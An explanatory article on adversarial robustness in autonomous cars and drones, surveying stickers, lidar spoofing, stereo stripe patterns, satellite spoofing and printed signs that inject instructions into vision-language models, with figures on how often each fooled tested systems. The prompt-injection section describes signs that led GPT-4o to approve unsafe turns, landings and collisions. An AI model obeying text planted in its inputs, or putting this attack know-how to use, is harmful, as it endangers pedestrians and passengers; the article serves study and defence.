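# Adversarial robustness and trustworthy AI in safety-critical cyber-physical systems

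## What is a safety-critical cyber-physical system, and when is its AI trustworthy?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software senses a physical process and acts on it in a loop. Self-driving cars, drones, airliners, power grids, insulin pumps and waterworks are examples. Such a system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Many of these systems now use a neural network, a model that learns its task from examples, to turn camera images and other sensor data into statements about the world such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". Adversarial robustness is the degree to which those statements stay correct when someone tries to make them wrong. Trustworthiness is broader and applies to the whole system.

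The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in 2017 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these systems as combining computation, communication, sensing and actuation with physical systems to fulfil "time-sensitive functions". A half-second delay is an annoyance in a web search, but in a braking command it lets a car at town speed travel another seven metres before it starts to brake.

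### From sensor to actuator

The loop has four stages. Sensing produces raw data, perception turns the data into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses what to do, and control converts the plan into commands for the actuators (the brakes, motors or valves that do the physical work). The actuators change the surroundings, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats.

*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, describes how this works in an autonomous car. Perception uses data from stereo cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to keep a model of the surroundings up to date. Planning simultaneously covers the whole trip, the next few seconds and the next fraction of a second. Control issues steering, acceleration and braking commands within a few milliseconds, so it must stay on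 board even when roadside computers take over some of the perception or planning. Neural networks are used mainly in perception, where they detect lanes, signs and people. In some cars they also do planning, and a few designs use a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands.

A drone has the same stages. It carries a camera, a satellite-positioning receiver and motion sensors. A neural network may pick out obstacles, a landing pad or a person to follow. At a lower level, a conventional flight controller adjusts the rotors many times a second to keep the drone level.

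In the water plant, by contrast, a small industrial computer follows fixed rules to open valves and start pumps, using sensor readings of tank levels, flow, pressure and chemical doses. These readings are already numbers, so there is little need for a neural network to interpret images. A network in such a plant more often works outside this control loop, forecasting demand or watching for readings that are inconsistent with each other. An attacker who fools that network does not directly open a valve, but the operators may fail to learn that someone has opened one.

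The harm done by a perception error therefore depends on the stages that follow. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, for which the operator paid a settlement of several million dollars. The perception system had misclassified the situation, so the planner began to pull over, which is ordinarily cautious, when the car should have stayed where it was.

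### A braking example

A short calculation shows how much time a perception system has. A car travels at 50 km/h, or v = 13.9 m/s, towards a pedestrian who stands in its lane. After perception first reports the pedestrian, t = 0.5 s pass before the brakes take hold, and the car then slows at a = 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 6.9 m + 13.8 m = 20.7 m.

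Suppose the network can detect a pedestrian at up to 40 m. That leaves 40 − 20.7 = 19.3 m beyond the stopping distance, which the car covers in about 1.4 s. At 20 images a second, the network has 27 images in which to detect the pedestrian. If we make the simplest assumption, that the planner brakes on a single detection, one detection among the 27 is enough. If the detection comes half a second after the last safe moment, the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

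The margin is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls from 27 images to 12 on a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², and to 3 at 70 km/h on the dry road.

### Accident, unfamiliar input and attack

Engineers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidental harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. Some definitions combine the two. Bagchi and colleagues use "perturbations" for attacks, environmental disruptions and hardware or software failures alike, and a passenger may well not care which of them caused the crash. But the 27 images show why anyone who has to collect evidence needs to treat three causes of wrong perception separately.

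One cause is random error, such as sensor noise, motion blur or an awkward shadow. If misses were independent, a network that misses the pedestrian in 10% of images would miss all 27 with probability 10⁻²⁷, and one that misses half the time would do so less than once in a hundred million approaches. The real probabilities are much higher, because images a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical and misses come in runs. Repetition still helps a great deal against intermittent errors.

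It helps far less against an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data on which the model was trained. A person carrying a large sheet of plywood might be one. Whatever confuses the network in the first image is still there in the twenty-seventh. But nobody arranges such encounters, so engineers can in principle estimate how often they happen by driving far enough in the places where the car will work.

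A deliberate attack can persist in the same way, and it also makes the estimate unreliable. The attacker picks the place, time and input on which the network does worst, and how often this happens depends on people's intentions, which can change suddenly. Millions of kilometres driven without incident are good evidence about how the system handles noise, fair evidence about how it handles rare objects, and almost no evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

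### Adversarial examples and types of attack

Let f be a perception model, x an input for which f gives the correct output y, and D a set of allowed changes. An adversarial example is an altered input x + d, with d in D, for which f(x + d) ≠ y.

Researchers disagree mostly about D, the set of allowed changes d. For images, they often allow any d that changes no pixel by more than a small amount ε, written ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε, so that a person sees no difference. Other choices limit the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm) or the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 norm). For a sticker on a road sign, pixels inside the sticker may take any colour that a printer can produce, and pixels outside it must stay the same. The definition of a wrong output also depends on the task. A classifier's single label is either right or wrong, but an object detector, which draws boxes around things, can miss a real pedestrian,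 report one who is not there, or put the box in the wrong place. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong output and untargeted if any will do.

Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so attackers search for d. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the output, then change every pixel in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, repeats this step many times and pulls d back into D after each one. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits the gradient approach to two research groups that found it independently in 2013. Researchers had already shown in 2004 how to get messages past simple spam filters.

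The attacker's knowledge of the model makes a large difference. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, including the model's structure and training data. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, but one that helps show how a system fares against the worst case. A black-box attack assumes almost no knowledge. The attacker can send inputs and read the outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to fool a classifier. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the result on the real target, since adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Grey-box attacks assume partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its parameters. Secrecy seems to offer little protection for a mass-produced car, because an attacker can buy one and experiment on it.

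Attacks also differ in how they reach the model. A digital attack edits the data after the sensor has recorded it. Somebody who can do this inside a moving car has already broken into its computer, and ordinary cybersecurity is the place to stop them. A physical attack goes through the world or the sensor, by way of a sticker, a sign, a laser or a radio signal. It needs no break-in, but the attacker loses fine control over d, because distance, angle, lighting and the camera itself all alter what arrives at the model. In the braking example the pedestrian's image nearly doubles in height between 40 m and 20.7 m, and an attack that works at one size may fail at another. Attackers respond by optimising over many simulated views at once:

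choose d in D to maximise the average, over transformations t, of L(f(t(x + d)), y),

where t stands for a change of distance, angle or light, and L measures how far the output is from the correct one. The method goes by the name of expectation over transformation.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Testing a defence only against attacks that predate it gives little evidence that it is robust. NIST says the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks. It asks that new defences be tested against strong adaptive attacks from the start.

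A threat model consists of what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they want. A claim such as "90% robust" is meaningless without one. The attacks that matter here target a model already in use. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, is a separate problem.

### What "trustworthy" adds to "accurate"

Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* quotes an international technical specification that defines accuracy as the closeness of a system's results to the true values. For a perception model, developers usually report accuracy as an average over a test set. A detector that finds 99% of the pedestrians in 10,000 test images is accurate by most people's standards. But the average does not show whether the missed 1% are scattered blurs that the detector would identify correctly in the next image,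 people in wheelchairs, or anyone standing beside a certain pattern. NIST's attack taxonomy describes an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and some of the best-known hardening methods reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A trustworthy system needs robustness, so that detection still works in rain, at dusk and under the changes in a stated set D. It also needs known limits. Engineers record these as the operational design domain, which is the road, weather, speed and location conditions they designed the system for. A detector with a 40 m range belongs in a 50 km/h domain and should not be used in a faster one, because only 3 images are left at 70 km/h.

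Limits are of little use unless the machine can detect when it has passed them, so it needs a runtime monitor, a component that detects during operation when perception has become unreliable. In the braking example, the monitor has to work within the same 1.4 seconds as everything else. The machine then has to react safely, which is difficult because even shutting down can cause harm. A drone that cuts its motors will fall, for example. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, points out that no response is safe everywhere, since stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

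Showing that a system's AI is trustworthy requires evidence that people other than the designers can inspect. NIST's 2017 framework defines "assurance" as the level of confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities and functions as intended. Engineers commonly justify that confidence with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Published definitions of trustworthiness differ over whether it is a list of qualities or a single outcome. The NIST framework lists security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. The Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry body, uses the same five. Its definition, as reported in Control Engineering's *IIoT trustworthiness for cyber-physical systems defined*, adds the trade-offs among them under environmental disturbances, human errors, system faults and attacks. For AI in general, NIST's *AI Risks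 and Trustworthiness* (2023), which the agency is now revising, has a longer list that includes fairness and explainability.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* defines "sustained safe success" as an outcome in which the system keeps completing its intended tasks reliably, despite variation in itself and its environment, while risk stays within acceptable bounds. Strong task performance cannot make up for a lack of safety, or the reverse. A car that never moves harms nobody but fails this definition, as does one that completes nearly every trip but occasionally kills someone. Any claim of trustworthiness applies only to a particular configuration, task, environment and body of evidence, so it may no longer hold after a software update or in a new city.

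The list has a clear advantage for work on attacks because it names security. The one-line outcome definition, sustained safe success, mentions only "environmental and system variation", so a hurried reader could forget the attacker, although the survey itself does discuss malicious inputs. Neither definition settles how much risk is acceptable. The outcome definition is the better guide to whether the whole system is trustworthy, because no component can satisfy it alone. The survey warns that parts which pass their own checks can still make an untrustworthy system if their assumptions do not match. For example, a car might combine a detector that is reliable up to 40 m with a planner that is sound if the detector's range is 60 m. Both could pass their tests, and the car could still hit a pedestrian.

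## How can an attacker make a machine misperceive the world?

A camera records brightness, while a lidar or a satellite-navigation receiver records when signals arrive. Software uses these measurements to infer, for example, that a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. The inference relies on assumptions, such as that a laser pulse of the right wavelength is the lidar's own echo. A physical attack makes one of these assumptions false, even though the sensor may be working perfectly.

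### Printed patterns

Distance limits how much detail of a printed pattern reaches the model. If a camera shows an object 1 m wide as 100 pixels across at 10 m, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 75 pixels at that distance and 19 at 40 m. A printed detail 1 cm across fills one pixel at 10 m, but at 40 m it is only a quarter of a pixel wide and blends into its surroundings. A block 20 cm across still spans five pixels at 40 m.

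Expectation over transformation, which averages over many simulated views, finds patterns that survive these changes. For a small change d to the printed colours, the model's error in view t rises by about g_t · d, where the gradient g_t gives the effect of each colour change in that view. Over N views the average rise is

(1/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) · d.

The effect of fine detail tends to change sign from one view to the next, so its average over N views shrinks roughly as 1/√N, to about a tenth after 100 views. A large block has much the same effect in every view, so averaging hardly reduces it. The optimisation therefore favours big, high-contrast shapes. Attackers can include changes of brightness, blur and printer colour in the same average, but a condition they leave out, such as a low sun behind the sign, may still make the attack fail.

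In the best-known demonstration, from 2017 and 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). A neural network labelled it a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. They had white-box access to the network and gave it images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first. No car acted on the wrong label in this test.

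A flat sticker also covers only part of an object and works from a limited range of angles. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) instead presents a texture that covers a vehicle's whole surface and is designed to mislead a network that estimates distance from a single camera. The texture was optimised to work on different vehicle types and in rain and fog. Printed textures on model vehicles caused distance errors of more than 10 m.

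The attacker can also tamper with the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks on the scene, such as patches and projections, from attacks on the camera, such as stickers on the lens. A mark on the lens produces a consistent flaw in the captured images, so the attacker has less need to plan for changing distances and angles. However, somebody needs physical access to the car's camera to make the mark.

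### False laser returns

A lidar fires a laser pulse, times the echo and computes the distance as r = c·τ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ the delay. An echo from a pedestrian 30 m away returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the measured point by 1.5 m. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a cloud of points. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), an attacker's pulse travels through the same physical channel as the real echo, and the sensor accepts it as legitimate.

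The simplest attack records the lidar's pulses and sends them back. Replayed pulses arrive late, so the false points cannot appear closer to the car than the attacker is. To place false points nearer, the attacker must predict where the lidar will scan next and fire before the real echo returns. This is possible with older models, which scan in a fixed pattern, but many newer models randomise their timing. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe this randomisation as a direct obstacle to such injection attacks.

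An attacker can remove an object without any prediction. The attacker floods the lidar with pulses stronger than the real echoes, which breaks the object's outline into scattered points. Some newer lidars resist this with a "fingerprint". They appear to send pulses in pairs, vary the interval within each pair, and accept only echoes with the matching interval. If the attacker's pulses come fast enough, some will match by chance. Sato and colleagues achieved the necessary rate by firing only while the lidar scanned the object they wanted to hide, which requires rough, grey-box knowledge of the scan's timing.

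Earlier experiments took place in laboratories or used targets moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues, who presented their results at a security conference in February 2025, tested the attack at road speed. They rented a private road and stood a pedestrian beside it, 2 m from the driving lane. A human driver approached with a lidar on the vehicle's roof, making four runs at each of six speeds up to 60 km/h, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 m away. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detection software missed the pedestrian. Livox Horizon is a recent lidar without the fingerprint check, and Hesai AT128 has it.

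| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The result for the Horizon is strong. With the half-second delay and hard braking of the earlier example, a car at 60 km/h needs about 28 m to stop. If its software first detected a pedestrian in the lane at 20 m, the car would hit them at about 39 km/h. The AT128 result is harder to interpret. Beyond 50 m the attack clearly works, but between 20 and 30 m the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The researchers attribute the weaker attack at close range to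 their receiver, which sometimes missed the lidar's pulses, but the software's poor performance without an attack makes any effect at that range impossible to measure.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, and carrying an older lidar with a fixed scan pattern. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car. Under a removal attack, it drove into the mock car at up to 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, they injected a phantom wall, and the vehicle stopped and stayed stopped until the attack ended. They therefore showed the attack working at road speed with a human driver, but showed driving software causing a crash only at walking pace. They attribute the low speed to their test site and expect the attack to work on a fast autonomous vehicle too, though they note that commercial robotaxis may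 have unpublished countermeasures.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of points attackers can inject has grown from 140 in 2020 to 4,200 with a later laser device and 16,000 with electromagnetic interference. The researchers also simulated injection and removal attacks on recorded drives from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and ran nine detectors on the altered data. Detectors that did better on ordinary data tended to withstand removal better and injection worse. The researchers attribute the weakness against injection to a common training practice in which developers paste recorded objects into other scenes to create more examples. A phantom car made from recorded points resembles those examples. The simulation assumes that the attacker's hardware performs as it did in earlier experiments, so the comparison between detectors is more reliable than any single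 success rate.

Many cars also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching the point cloud to a stored map. False points can spoil the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a way to choose attack locations where this matching is most fragile. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack shifted the position estimated by each of three common algorithms by more than 4.2 m, which is more than a typical lane width.

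### Repeating stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software looks for the same point in the left and right images and measures the sideways shift s between them, in pixels. The distance is then

Z = F·B / s,

where F is the focal length in pixels and B the gap between the lenses. With F = 700 and B = 0.12 m, a car 10 m ahead produces a shift of 8.4 pixels.

The calculation depends on finding the right match, and stripes create several plausible ones. If stripes on the back of the car repeat every 3 pixels, shifts of 5.4 and 11.4 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15.6 m and 7.4 m, fit almost as well as the correct shift of 8.4 pixels. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the way cameras sample a scene into pixels and to their calibration, both of which can influence the match the software chooses.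 An attacker can exploit this with simple patterns, without adversarial machine learning.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi tested two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) adds that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and tested the attack at a controlled facility. The results at up to 40 km/h come from a simulator. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error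 without an attacker.

Other research suggests that stripes are less dependable. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that textures that simply repeat fool stereo software in edited images but work poorly as physical patches. Both findings may be right, because making a car appear too close for half a second is enough to cause braking, whereas a patch that hides an obstacle has to keep working as the vehicle approaches. In an older attack, from 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues created false depth by projecting light at stereo cameras. They used lens flare as well as matching errors to make drones and vehicles register obstacles that did not exist.

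### Text taken as a command

Some experimental robots and cars use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Developers hope that its general knowledge will help in situations missing from the training data. The model can read a road sign or a flagger's board, but it has no reliable way to separate text that describes the scene from text that its operator wants it to follow. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions on an object in the street, which UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls "environmental indirect prompt injection". Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the material that a language model processes.

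*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for designing such signs. A second language model proposes short phrases, tries them on several images, and uses the results to propose better ones. A search program then tests combinations of phrase, lettering colour and background, keeps the best, and focuses on similar ones. The aim is a single sign that produces the attacker's chosen answer in as many images as possible. This uses the same averaging idea that keeps printed patterns effective.

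Averaging over many images made the signs work better on new ones. In the drone-landing task, signs designed for one image each succeeded 84.4% of the time on those images but only 48.4% on new ones. A sign designed for many images at once succeeded 72.8% of the time on those images and 71.4% on new ones. Wording mattered more than appearance. Signs with well-chosen colours but badly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for good words in plain colours and 72.8% for good words in well-chosen colours.

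The researchers tried three tasks, and the following rates are for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024:

- In DriveLM, a research system that asks a model questions about six camera images and derives a driving action, the signs succeeded in 81.8% of trials. In one of them the model recommended a left turn across a crossing with pedestrians on it.
- In drone landing, a sign drew the drone to an unsafe roof in 72.8% of trials. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1%, perhaps from an earlier version of the study. When the team let a simulated drone fly the whole approach past a sign with the words "Safe to land", it chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs, against none without the sign.
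- In aerial tracking, the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car led the software to identify it as the police car it was looking for. Burbano and colleagues give a success rate of 95.5% in their introduction and 92% in their detailed results.

InternVL, a smaller open-weight model, was generally harder to fool, but the signs still worked in more than half the trials on each task.

They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle that had another robot in its path. With a sign on the robot ahead, GPT-4o ordered the vehicle to proceed in 87.8% of cases, compared with 4.3% without a sign. In one case, its written explanation mentioned the collision risk and then cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

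The researchers tested these attacks on driving images from a public dataset, simulated drone scenes and a laboratory robot vehicle, not on production cars. They used GPT-4o and InternVL, which are general-purpose models, without training them for driving. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer, and in most tests no separate planner or collision check could reject that answer. The attacker could query the model beforehand and knew its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. How a production car responds to a physical attack also depends on the rest of the machine.

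### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. For satellite i at a known position sᵢ, it measures

Rᵢ = |p − sᵢ| + c·b,

where p is the receiver's position and b the error of its clock. Four measurements are enough to solve for the three coordinates of p and for b. The signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them.

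Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position, and the machine can usually detect the loss. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, so the receiver continues to report a position, but the position is wrong. Spoofing is possible because the format of ordinary civilian signals is public and many receivers do not check where a signal came from. If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver's clock correction absorbs the delay and the computed position stays the same. To change the position, the attacker has to give each signal a different delay, and the delays must all be consistent with one false position. A difference of 100 nanoseconds corresponds to 30 m of measured distance. A careful attacker starts from the true position and shifts it slowly, since a sudden jump is easy to notice.

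*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, cites a yacht that false GPS signals diverted from its planned route in 2013. University of Texas researchers sent the signals as an experiment, with the owner's consent. The survey also describes successful attacks on commercial civilian receivers, and one on the downward-facing optical sensor that some drones use to measure their movement over the ground. An error of a few metres can put a car in the wrong lane, but most automated cars also use cameras, lidar or wheel sensors to locate themselves. A small drone or a ship in open water has fewer alternatives.

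### What each attack requires

| Attack | Knowledge | Means | Time it must last | Most realistic test described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | The model or a good substitute | A print in view of the camera | As long as the wrong output must persist | Frames from a moving car, with no automated response |
| Lidar injection | The exact scan pattern | An aimed laser device | A few scans | Driving software in control at 15 km/h |
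| Lidar removal | Little, or rough scan timing | A laser device that tracks the car | Many scans in a row | Human driver at 60 km/h, driving software at 5 km/h |
| Stereo stripes | The camera's geometry, for a chosen distance | A projected or printed pattern | Half a second for braking | Emergency braking in a real driving test |
| Text on a sign | The system prompt and query access | A sign in view of the camera | One decision | Photographs from a small robot |
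| Satellite spoofing | The public signal format and the target's position | A radio transmitter | Until the target is off course | A yacht at sea |

Signs and stickers need the least equipment. The attacker can prepare them in advance and leave once they are in place, although passers-by can also read a sign in plain language. Burbano and colleagues showed that Chinese, Spanish and mixed-language signs work too, and these are less conspicuous on an English-speaking street. The roadside lidar device cost about $2,300 in parts, plus laboratory instruments worth several times as much. The lidar team assumed a straight, flat road, and an attacker would also need considerable skill in optics.

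How long an attacker can sustain an attack matters as much as the equipment. *SoK* (2025), a survey that follows sensor attacks through to their consequences, rates the continuity needed as high for lidar object removal and medium for disturbing lidar positioning. The harm from both attacks depends on the car giving lidar more weight than its other sensors.

In the braking example, hiding an object is much harder than creating a phantom. Suppose that the planner brakes on a single detection and that the 27 images are independent. An attack that hides the pedestrian in 96% of images would hide them in all 27 only a third of the time, while an attack that creates a phantom in just 4% of images would cause at least one false detection in two thirds of approaches. Real images are not independent, which makes hiding a pedestrian easier. Requiring several detections before braking makes the planner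 less vulnerable to phantoms, but it also makes pedestrians easier to hide.

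## When does a fooled model lead to a dangerous action?

An attack on a perception model succeeds at the model level if the model's output is wrong, and at the system level if the whole machine behaves wrongly. Most published success rates are model-level. They measure the share of images in which a network missed or mislabelled something, often in tests without a vehicle. The most realistic tests are closed-loop, meaning that the machine's actions change what its sensors record next, so errors can build up or correct themselves.

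The planner in the braking example acted on a single detection. Detectors make too many brief mistakes for that to work well in traffic, so driving software usually puts a tracker, a prediction module and sensor fusion between the detector and the planner. Each can shrink or enlarge an error.

### How tracking, fusion and planning absorb errors

A tracker links detections of the same object from one image to the next and estimates the object's position and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the position and then corrects the prediction by part of its difference from the new measurement:

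new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction),

where the gain K lies between 0 and 1. Take a stationary object, hold K at 0.3, and let one measurement be wrong by 5 m. The estimate moves by 1.5 m, and after ten correct measurements the error is down to 4 cm. If the attacker instead supplies the same false measurement ten times in a row, the error grows to 5 · (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 4.9 m. An attacker who can fool the detector once achieves little, while one who can keep it up for a second at ten measurements a second moves the object almost the full distance.

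Trackers also keep an object after the detector loses it, typically for up to three seconds, so occasional missed detections do not make them drop a pedestrian they have already found.

With sensor fusion, the camera may still pick up an object that an attacker has deleted from the lidar data. Researchers have seldom checked how much this helps. *SoK* counts 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been tested against a system with fusion.

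The error also has to affect the planner's decision. A phantom car directly ahead makes almost any planner stop the vehicle. But a missed stop sign leads to a crash only if something is crossing, and a late detection only if the vehicles are moving fast enough for the delay to matter. *SoK* concludes that such indirect errors cause collisions or hard braking only in carefully designed scenarios.

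### Sign-hiding stickers on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how well published attacks on traffic-sign recognition work on cars the public can buy. These systems use a camera behind the windscreen to find signs and display them to the driver. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer them.

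The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and labelled them C1 to C4. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both, giving five pairings of car and sign.

The team tested three published designs for stickers that hide a sign from a detector. RP₂ comes from the group behind the 2017 stop-sign stickers, while SIB and FTE date from 2019 and 2022. Because these were black-box attacks, the team optimised each sticker against one of two public substitutes, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. They drove each of the 30 combinations of five pairings, three attacks and two detectors three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it,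 meaning before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6 runs in 90, or 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models the attacker had not seen.

| Attack | Reported rate on unseen models | Successful combinations on the cars |
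|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 (C2, stop sign) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 (C2, stop sign) |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work best. FTE had the highest rate and had already fooled one unnamed commercial car in its designers' tests, but it never worked in these tests. RP₂ had the lowest rate but hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. C2 may be easier to fool than academic detectors. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms or take years to adopt newer models, but could not check either explanation.

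The attacks' designers had not released their code, so the team rebuilt all three from the papers. On the original models, the rebuilt RP₂ scored 60.5% (63.5% published), SIB 84.5% (60.5% published), and FTE 98.7% (98.8% published). Faulty copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The 84 failures together are much better evidence, although runs with the same printed sign in the same light are not independent. All the tests took place on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h). A person drove, and the system only displayed a symbol, so the tests were not closed-loop. They tested whether the whole recognition system was fooled, which a model-level test cannot do, but not whether a car would then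 run a stop sign.

The 6.67% and the 51.6% also measure different things. The papers report the share of images in which an academic detector missed the sign, while the road test has one result each time a car approached a sign. Part of the gap may come from stickers that do not fool the cars' detectors at all, and part from how the cars combine many images into one decision.

### Cars that remember signs

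To find out how the cars combine images, the team parked each one, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory in every run, and C1 never did. A tracker would have dropped the sign within a few seconds, but these three cars keep it until they pass its position.

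Such a memory changes the odds for an attacker. Let d be the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to detect and store a sign. The approach then contains

m = d / (v·t)

segments, each of which gives the car a chance to store what its detector reports. Suppose the attack succeeds in each segment with probability x, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attacker must succeed in all m segments, because the car will remember the sign if it detects it once:

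P(hide) = x · x · … · x = xᵐ.

To make a false sign appear, one success is enough, because the car will remember the false sign too. The attacker fails only by failing in every segment, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ, so

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.8 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds with probability 0.8⁵ = 33%, and making a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%. With x = 0.5, the probabilities are 3% and 97%. For the same x, hiding a sign is never easier than making a false one appear, because hiding must succeed in every segment, while a false sign only needs to appear in one.

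Like the images in the braking example, the segments are not really independent. If a sticker either works or fails for the whole approach, both probabilities are x. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence.

An attack's success also depends on the car's speed, which affects how far the road test applies. If the car can detect a sign from 30 m and needs one second to store it, it has about 2.2 segments at 30 mph, and an attack with x = 0.8 hides the sign in 61% of approaches. At 5 mph it has 13.4 segments, and the same attack succeeds in only 5%. For the three cars with a memory, the slow test was therefore considerably harder for the attacker than ordinary driving would be.

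Wang and colleagues applied a version of the formula to the three hiding attacks in their white-box form, using printed stop signs outdoors. They let x vary with distance and averaged the result over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table gives the share of images in which each attack hid the sign and the calculated success rate against a car with a memory.

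| Distance to sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Calculated, with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP₂'s success rate drops from 56.8% to 6.6% because the attack stops working as the car gets close. The 6.6% was calculated from an academic detector's results, not measured on a car. The calculation also counts the attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it, but a late detection may not leave a car that has to stop by itself enough room. With the half-second delay and hard braking of the earlier example, a car at 30 mph needs about 19.5 m to stop, and RP₂ hides the sign almost perfectly until the car is 20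 m away. The calculated rate is a reasonable measure of whether the driver ever sees the symbol, but it understates the danger to an automated car.

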